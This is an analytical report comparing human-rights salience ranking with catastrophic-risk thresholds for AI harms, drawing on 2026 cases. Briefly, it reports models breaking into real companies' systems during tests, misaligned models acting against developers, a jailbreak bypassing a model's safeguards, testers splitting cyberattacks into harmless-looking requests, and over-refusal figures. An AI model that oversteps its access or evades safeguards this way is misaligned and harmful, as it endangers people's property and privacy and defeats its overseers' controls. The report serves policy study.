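A single-incident condition, like the one in California's definition of catastrophic risk, excludes harm A because its injuries happen separately. It would still exclude harm A if there were 200,000 injuries instead of 2,000. The way victims are grouped also matters. If a law required more than 50 victims in one incident, it would cover 20 accidents that each injured 100 people but not 40 accidents that each injured 50, even though both add up to 2,000 injuries.

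Sudden disasters may warrant different treatment because ten thousand casualties in one day can overwhelm hospitals that could have treated the same number over a year. Separate incidents also give a developer the chance to correct a fault after the first few victims. This second reason assumes that the developer does correct it, but Harm A injures 2,000 people every year, so any lessons from the early cases have not been enough to prevent more.

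When ranking risks, it makes more sense to add up harms that share a cause. If one flaw in the model leads to all 2,000 injuries, correcting it could prevent them all, even though they happen separately. The UN definition of scope allows this because it includes everyone affected, whether they are harmed together or separately.

Adding up every loss, however small, would go too far. If a slow update wastes one minute for each of a model's 500 million users, the total is about 950 years, or roughly 12 human lifetimes. A developer that simply added up lost time might rank the slow update above a fault that kills ten people. A salience ranking avoids this by excluding the delay, because losing a minute is not a harm to a human right. It helps less with small but real harms to rights, such as minor breaches of privacy that affect millions of people.

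### Extreme harms with tiny or unknown probabilities

An invented harm, C, would kill everyone alive, more than eight billion people, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year. Its expected harm is about eight deaths a year, so C ranks below both A and B if a death counts as ten injuries. Ranking by severity puts C first, as it would any form of human extinction. Without a lower limit on probability, anyone who could imagine a terrible enough outcome could put it at the top of the developer's list.

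Expected harm does not solve the problem when nobody knows the probability. If the chance of C is instead one in a million, its expected harm is about 8,000 deaths a year, and C ranks first by a wide margin. No test of a model could distinguish those two probabilities, and most people would describe both as "almost never".

The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework covers potential harms that have "some likelihood" of occurring, but it gives no minimum probability. Read literally, the phrase excludes only impossible harms.

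In practice, the company sets the limit, though the framework provides a check for outsiders who verify the company's report. They look for the issues one would expect from its sector, business model and recent history, and the company should have a reasonable explanation if an expected issue is missing or an unexpected one appears. This check should work well for a clothing brand, but verifiers of a frontier developer's report might disagree about whether to expect human extinction on the list.

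Governments could set the limit instead. The official commentary to Principle 24 lets companies decide which harms to address first only "in the absence of specific legal guidance". In a draft chapter of *The UNGP*, his commentary on the principles, law professor Larry Catá Backer (2025) infers that states can guide how companies prioritise. California's requirement that a catastrophic risk be "foreseeable and material" is such a limit, though it also lacks a number.

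When nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe, a developer may do better to require a plausible mechanism than to set a minimum probability. It would list the catastrophe only if it could describe each step from the model to the harm and had evidence that the crucial steps were possible. A model helping a novice make a known pathogen would qualify, because developers can test for that help, but a scenario that doesn't explain how the model would end the world would not. This approach still requires judgement, but an outsider can dispute a missing step more easily than an estimate of one in a billion.

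### Current estimates and how far they differ

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are far above one in a billion, but they vary widely. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical and cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

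The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used a much higher bar for catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The survey also asked about a slow future, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

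A third group of estimates concerns human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of AI researchers in 2023 with those of an audience at Harvard University.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, without new safeguards | 21.5% (mean) |
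| The same experts | Catastrophe from false information by 2030, without new safeguards | 12.8% (mean) |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid (medians) |
| The same experts | The same catastrophe, by 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| The same experts | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% (median) |
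| 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Much the same outcome | 50.5% (mean) |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from differences in the questions. Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is fairly low. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even with slow AI progress. AI does not cause all of these losses, but an expert who added up several years of AI-assisted fraud could reach $100 billion without assuming any single disaster. Some of the catastrophes in the survey may therefore be closer to harm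 A than to harm B.

Saeri and colleagues also warn that their averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. Readers cannot combine the 18 risks into one overall probability, because the survey did not ask for one and the risks probably overlap. Selection bias is also a concern, especially for the Harvard audience, who chose to attend an event on existential risk.

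Even allowing for all this, people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent individuals' estimates of the probability of "doom", though they do not all mean the same thing by the word. The estimates range from 10–20% for the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and the paper notes that others put the risk near zero.

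In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a project that brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points, and debate moved neither side much towards the other. The answer to one of the most useful short-term questions the project identified was expected to close the gap by only about one point. The two groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. A developer that waits for experts to agree could therefore wait a long time.

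### What a developer can do with the spread

How much this disagreement matters depends on which of the three rules a developer uses. Suppose a developer compares harm A with the death of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people. Even at the slow-progress estimate of 0.08% by 2030, the expected harm from the catastrophe is 640,000 deaths. Harm A would injure about 8,000 people between 2027 and 2030, so the catastrophe ranks first under any plausible weighting.

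But one developer cannot remove the whole risk. Suppose its safeguards could eliminate a thousandth of the risk, while the same money could prevent harm A entirely. The safeguards would then save an expected 640 lives if AI progress is slow and 8,000 if it is rapid. If one death is weighted as equal to between 1 and 12.5 injuries, preventing harm A is the better choice under slow progress, and the safeguards are better under rapid progress. The choice of average can matter just as much. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the mean estimate was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

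Ranking risks by severity puts the catastrophe first whether its probability is 0.08% or 10%. Its main advantage here is that the developer does not have to decide which experts to believe about that probability. But the developer must still decide whether to spend a tenth of its safety budget on preventing the catastrophe or nine-tenths, and a sceptic and a pessimist would give very different answers.

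With a capability threshold, a company can also avoid the disagreement until it has to decide how much delay or expense to accept. If a safeguard would delay a useful model by a year, the decision depends heavily on whether the chance of disaster is one in a thousand or one in ten.

### Marginal risk

The developer in the example could affect only a thousandth of the risk. Some companies go further and argue that their decision to go ahead should depend partly on marginal risk, the risk their model adds to what is already available. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". OpenAI limits its Preparedness Framework to capabilities that create "new risks of severe harm".

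The argument is persuasive when anyone really can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model. Withholding a new model then protects nobody, and the developer could spend its effort on a harm it can prevent. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier piece that raised a worry about careless competitors much like Anthropic's and suggested putting "escape clauses" into early voluntary commitments.

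Measuring a new model's risk against existing models can hide the total increase, because each release can raise the baseline. If existing models create harm B's 1% yearly chance, a new model that raises it to 1.1% adds ten expected deaths a year. If ten developers in turn each add that much, the chance doubles to 2% and expected deaths rise from 100 to 200 a year, although no developer added more than ten. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For example, when Anthropic compares a model's help with new biological weapons to that of the best AI of 2023, it counts all the progress since then, including its rivals'.

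The UN Guiding Principles contain no exception for harm that a competitor would have caused anyway. A clothing brand cannot excuse forced labour in its factory because a rival would have placed the same order. The United Nations guide also tells companies not to lower their own standards where national law gives people too little protection, and the same reasoning seems to apply where competitors are careless. A company's share of a harm still matters, because the OECD does not treat trivial involvement as a contribution, but that share affects what the company owes rather than how severe the harm is.

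Anthropic's policy partly guards against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to proceed, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. GovAI points out that these reports cover both overall and marginal risk, which gives Anthropic a way to signal that industry-wide risk has become unacceptable. Publishing both makes it easier to notice if ten small additions have doubled a risk, but it does not prevent that from happening.

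### Whether benefits can make up for harm

The same risk reports must explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The United Nations guide is stricter about harm to rights, for which it finds "no equivalent of a carbon off-set". An airline can offset its emissions by paying someone else to cut theirs, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. But if a patient loses her sight because of a model's mistake, the model's help to other patients does not make up for her loss.

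The rule also prevents a company from choosing which good deeds to count against which injuries. Backer describes ranking as an alternative to balancing rights against each other, because even the person ranked last still has a claim.

Yet withholding a useful model can harm people too. Suppose, in another invented case, that the model behind harm A also helps doctors save 3,000 lives a year. Withdrawing it would prevent 2,000 grave injuries but lead to 3,000 deaths. A developer that ignored the benefits would have to count this as progress, even though the patients who died also had rights to life and health.

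The two positions can be reconciled. Under the United Nations guide, a company should stop or change an activity that causes harm, but some harm may remain unavoidable, in which case the company has to provide a remedy. The developer can therefore consider the 3,000 lives when it decides whether to keep the model available, but it must still compensate people for their injuries and keep looking for a version of the model that helps the doctors and injures fewer people.

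Benefits are a weaker justification for harm B. Someone who agrees to a risky operation stands to gain from it and could have refused. The 10,000 people harm B might kill may never have used the model or had any say in its release, and nobody could compensate them afterwards.

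## Whether the two approaches lead to different decisions

The difference between the two rankings matters in practice only if it would change what a company does. Developers that rank harms differently might still add the same safeguards and release their models on the same day. The table below applies both approaches to five kinds of harm. A harm counts as salient if it would rank high under the UN definition of severity, and as catastrophic if it would meet a threshold in the Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind frameworks, or California's legal definition.

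| Case | Salient? | Meets a catastrophic threshold? | What followed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of real people made with Grok | Yes: grave, widespread and hard to undo | No | Investigations by several governments; a pledge from xAI |
| Harm to chatbot users in a mental crisis | Yes: can be fatal | No | Anthropic tested for it, changed its app's instructions and released the model |
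| State surveillance with language models | Yes: can lead to imprisonment | No | Anthropic published worse test results and released the models |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes: mass death | Yes, for known weapons | Filters, vetting of users and protection of the weights, then release |
| Models that entered real companies' systems during tests | Less clearly: privacy and property | The ability can, but the damage did not | An outside investigation, paused training and new monitoring |

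### The images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available through his social network X. Around the start of 2026, users were asking it to undress people in photographs, including children, and sharing the results. Abrahams (2026), in *AI development requires an ‘all of society approach’*, does not name the tool but appears to describe the same episode. She reports about 3 million intimate images made without consent in two weeks, of which 23,000 seemed to depict children. That is roughly 150 images a minute. The number of victims is uncertain because the figure counts images, but even at 30 images per person there would be 100,000.

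A salience ranking would put this harm near the top for any developer of an image tool. It would not have met any catastrophic threshold, because the images caused neither mass death nor a billion dollars of property damage. People could already make such images with older models, so the risk would probably not have met OpenAI's "net new" criterion either.

Abrahams calls the harm foreseeable, and almost a year earlier BSR had described people using image models to "undress" others. A developer that ranked its risks by severity could have tested such requests before release and blocked them, without knowing who its users would be. Musk's companies also controlled both the model and the network where people shared the images, so they did not have the usual problem of trying to influence a separate deployer.

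Still, a ranking might have changed nothing, because no rule would have required xAI to act on it. Most of the pressure came from governments. Regulators in Australia, France, India and the UK, as well as the European Commission, opened formal investigations within days, according to Abrahams. The UK regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

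Even so, progress was slow. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom was still reporting on the Grok investigation in mid-October, in a separate update (Ofcom, 2026).

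### Users in crisis and people under surveillance

Deaths after conversations with chatbots happen one at a time, so they do not meet these thresholds, but developers do test for this harm. Before releasing the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had another AI play users in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic judged that the model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of these conversations without a system prompt (the standing instructions an app gives a model), and in 94% with the system prompt from Anthropic's own app.

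These percentages are not estimates of how many real users would get a safe answer, because Anthropic's experts designed the simulated users and the tests left out some safeguards the company adds in its products. The 60% also has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so the model may be no better than Mythos 5, which scored 54%.

Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm could help people cope, though in answers that discouraged self-harm and directed people to human support. Anthropic partly fixed the problem before launch by changing its app's instructions. So a test can lead to a better safeguard even when no threshold requires one.

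A company that builds a companion app on the same model has to write its own instructions, and Anthropic encourages it to add comparable safeguards. A human rights assessment would also cover how many companies do so and what Anthropic could do about the rest. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) lists contract terms among the ways a developer can use its leverage over the companies that build apps. Given the 34-point gap between the two test results, requiring good instructions might protect more users than another small improvement to the model.

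State surveillance is harder to document because a government that uses a model to watch its critics has little reason to disclose it. BSR's example, about searches of security camera footage, is hypothetical. But the harm could be extreme without reaching a threshold. If a government used a model to identify 10,000 critics and imprisoned them, there might be no deaths or property damage.

Anthropic's tests include attempts to track people and to profile dissidents. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 also did worse than Opus 5 in this area. Anthropic released both models. The extra safeguards in its products may make up for some of the decline, but a developer that had ranked surveillance among its most salient risks would have had to explain why two models released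 within a month did worse than their predecessors.

### Biological weapons and the break-ins during tests

Both approaches rank help with biological weapons as a top risk and lead to similar safeguards. Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1 in this area low, "but still not negligible", with its filters, access controls and security in place. BSR rejects "risk tolerance", by which it means a company accepting some risk to people and doing little or nothing more about it. BSR acknowledges that perfect mitigation is impossible, so its approach would not necessarily have stopped the release. But it would require Anthropic to keep reducing the risk even if the model never reached the next threshold.

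A company can also move a threshold while the danger stays the same. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could significantly help people trying to make them, but now a model must be able to replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls this a strictly harder test and objects that Anthropic described the change as a clarification in its system card but as a revision in the policy itself. Anthropic's August risk report lists it in the table of contents as an updated threshold. Mowshowitz's reading seems right, since a model could greatly help a weapons team without replacing the specialist the team lacks. The change would not affect a salience ranking, because an epidemic is equally severe under either wording.

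The break-ins during tests are almost the reverse of the Grok case. A human rights assessment of the break-in at Hugging Face would cover whose personal data OpenAI's models could reach and whether anyone had told those people. Unless the models exposed a great deal of personal data, the break-in probably harmed people far less severely than the Grok images did. Under a capability framework, the same break-in is a warning that a model can do something much worse. OpenAI later paused some training and tightened its monitoring.

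Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" because incidents in its own cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

The contrast between the Grok images and the Hugging Face break-in does not prove that thresholds cause companies to neglect present harms, because xAI and OpenAI are different companies and xAI might have responded slowly under any framework. Anthropic's releases are better evidence because they all come from one company. Anthropic has published what it will do if a model becomes much better at helping with weapons, but its scaling policy has no equivalent for a model that becomes more willing to help with surveillance.

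### One system card and ten rights

The table below matches the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to the ten rights in the B-Tech taxonomy. Anthropic did not organise the card this way, and some tests are relevant to several rights. "The app" means Anthropic's consumer chatbot.

| Right | Relevant tests | Main result | Threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | Weapons; suicide and self-harm; disordered eating | Able to help with known weapons but not to replace the experts needed for new ones; 60% of long self-harm conversations appropriate, 94% in the app | For weapons only |
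| Equality and non-discrimination | Questions that invite stereotypes; performance in several languages | 89.9% correct when the text gave the answer, 100% when it did not | No |
| Owning property | Cyberattacks and malicious code | The strongest cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released | No |
| Privacy | Tracking and surveillance; attacks that hide instructions in text the model reads | Worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance; mixed evidence elsewhere | No |
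| Freedom of thought | Simulated influence campaigns | Within the range of a threshold for manipulation, but judged inconclusive | Yes, in a separate framework |
| Expression and access to information | Refusals of harmless questions; factual errors | No refusals without a system prompt, 0.34% in the app; more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5 | No |
| Taking part in public affairs | Election requests; political even-handedness | Refused 99.67% of harmful election requests and none of 300 harmless ones | No |
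| Work and earning a living | None on jobs or pay | None | No |
| Rights of the child | Sexual exploitation and grooming | 84% of long conversations appropriate, 100% in the app | No |
| Culture, art and science | None on copying creative work | None | No |

Eight of the ten rights have at least one relevant test. The other two mostly concern people who don't use the model. Anthropic states in the card that it works only with data-labelling platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe conditions, but it gives no figures for wages or workers' health. It also states that its web crawler follows the standard instructions that website owners can post. This helps artists who run their own sites and know about those instructions, but not artists whose pictures other people have copied to other sites.

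A test can also be relevant to a right without measuring the harm that matters most. In the bias test, one question describes two book club organisers, aged 78 and 22, and asks which was forgetful. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds that the younger one had forgotten some names, so the model should choose the 22-year-old. Mythos 5.1 did well, and its few errors leaned slightly away from stereotypes. But an employer needs to know whether the model rates a woman's CV below an identical one from a man, and the card's bias section doesn't include that comparison.

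None of Anthropic's thresholds stops a release automatically, but results on weapons are the most likely to delay one, because reaching the threshold for new weapons would have required broader safeguards. Its thresholds for sabotage and automated research do not correspond to any single human right.

Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for manipulation, but its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet laws such as California's and the EU's, does. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range of that threshold in a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to reveal differences between strong models and because its targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt the score and to build a better test, without which Anthropic can't tell whether the model has crossed the threshold.

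The card sets no minimum for the other rights. If the score on child safety conversations had been 50% instead of 84%, Anthropic might well have held the model back, but outsiders could not have pointed to a published minimum that required it to.

### Monitoring conversations and refusing questions

The two approaches can also conflict directly over safeguards such as monitoring conversations. BSR calls privacy an "enabling right" because people who feel watched are less likely to exercise other rights. Someone questioning their religion in a country that punishes apostasy may not ask a chatbot about it if the company keeps and reviews conversations.

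How intrusive monitoring is depends on how the developer does it. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day, ten of them about building a weapon. A filter that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent conversations would flag about 100,000 innocent ones a day. Employees who read everything it flagged would see more than 11,000 innocent conversations for each dangerous one. A second automatic check that cleared 99% of the innocent ones would leave about 1,000 a day for people to read. A filter that only blocked answers and stored nothing would be even less intrusive, but investigators would have no record of repeated attempts.

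Some attacks give developers a reason to monitor users more closely. In about 74 hours of testing, the outside company Trajectory Labs never got a complete cyberattack from Fable 5.1 alone. In a few cases, its testers split a task into requests that each looked harmless, then used a weaker model to finish it. To detect this, Anthropic might have to link a user's conversations over days or weeks, which would intrude much more on privacy than checking each message separately. A model that runs entirely on a user's own device can keep conversations private, but its developer can't monitor them.

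Refusals create a similar conflict with access to information. BSR gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to explain why a racial slur is offensive because the question contains the slur. Mythos 5.1 seems to avoid most mistakes of this kind, since it refused none of the harmless questions in Anthropic's main test when it had no system prompt. But Anthropic ran that test without the separate biology and cybersecurity filters, which may be the largest source of unnecessary refusals. Anthropic says the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless uses as a precaution, although less often than Fable 5's did at launch.

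A developer can reduce the burden by sending blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. For example, when certain filters block a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's products can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A student with an innocent question may still get a useful reply, and an attacker gets help only from the weaker model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most serious conflict of 2026 was over who could use a model. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

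The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration that used the technique to find a few minor, known security flaws, and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company called the order disproportionate.

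Schenck (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The US Department of Commerce had lifted the controls, and Anthropic had worked with officials on a new filter to block attempts to exploit security flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). Anthropic later published a framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which could give both sides a clearer basis for the next decision.

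### BSR's method applied to the order

BSR's method for handling conflicting rights, which it calls "counterbalancing", consists of five questions. BSR wrote them for companies, but they also suit a government order because they follow reasoning that human rights courts developed largely to judge states' actions. Here the order restricted equality and access to information to protect people from cyberattacks, which can deprive them of property, privacy and sometimes safety.

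BSR first asks whether the core of the restricted right can survive in another way. To some extent it could, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. A teacher in Brazil could still get a question answered, but users who needed Fable 5's greater ability, such as a company defending its network, had a weaker substitute.

The restriction must also have a legitimate aim. Preventing cyberattacks is clearly one, and states have long controlled exports of dangerous technology. But the letter did not explain the specific threat, so neither Anthropic nor its customers could judge whether the order served that aim.

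The next question is necessity, meaning whether the government could have achieved the same thing by other means. If Anthropic is right that other public models could find the same flaws, suspending Fable 5 removed little danger. The new filter also suggests that a narrower solution was possible. But the filter was not ready on 12 June, so a temporary suspension may have been the only quick option. The government may also have known something it did not disclose, and most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which was losing business.

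A restriction is proportionate if it is the least intrusive one that would work. The order failed this test more clearly. The concern was cybersecurity, but people also lost access to the model for translation, teaching and medical research. The government could have asked Anthropic to block cyber requests or send them to an older model while it built the new filter.

Finally, BSR asks whether the restriction discriminates. The order treated people differently because of their nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep access while cutting off a Canadian hospital's security team. In practice, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which removed most of the unequal treatment but extended the loss of access to all its American customers.

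A short pause on cyber requests from all users would have done better on the last two questions while pursuing the same aim. BSR's method doesn't always give such a clear answer. Its worked example from early 2025, about chatbots and elections, left open whether a developer needed to block all questions on the subject or could still give basic facts such as polling dates. A complete block is much harder to justify now that a model can refuse nearly all of the harmful election requests in a test without refusing any of the harmless ones.

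The same questions apply to the vetting that Anthropic uses for Mythos 5.1. Checking a person's purpose and employer is fairer than checking their nationality, because purpose and employer have some connection with what the person will do. But a well-known American laboratory may find it much easier to prove its good intentions than a small university in Malawi with no compliance office. An assessment of the programme should therefore look at who applies, who gets in and how long they wait.

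### What people get after a harm

After an incident, a company that uses capability thresholds will usually investigate, strengthen its safeguards and perhaps pause development. Of the two approaches, only the UN Guiding Principles address what the company owes the people already harmed.

By the standard BSR applies to image apps without effective safeguards, xAI probably contributed to the harm in the Grok case, and after the first reports it could no longer claim not to know about that harm. It would therefore owe the victims a remedy. It could search for and delete copies of the pictures, tell the people shown in them that the pictures exist, and pay compensation.

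X's public response focused on users. In early January, it warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. That does little for a woman who cannot find out who made a picture of her. A fine from Ofcom would not compensate her either, because the money would go to the state. To get compensation from xAI, she would still need to sue in a national court and have the means to do so.

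People harmed by a safeguard also need somewhere to complain. A virologist whose work a filter keeps blocking, or someone who lost an account because a monitoring system misclassified a novel as a plan to cause harm, should be able to have a person review the case. A developer that assessed only catastrophic risk might record both as acceptable errors. Under the UN Guiding Principles, they are possible harms to rights caused by the safeguard, and the developer would have to remedy any that proved real.

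Remedies can do much less after a catastrophe than after a smaller harm. If a model helped someone kill 100,000 people and courts awarded the families $1 million per death, the developer would owe $100 billion, which could bankrupt it before most families received anything. For such a risk, following the UN Guiding Principles leads in practice to the same decision as using a capability threshold, which is to have safeguards ready before release.
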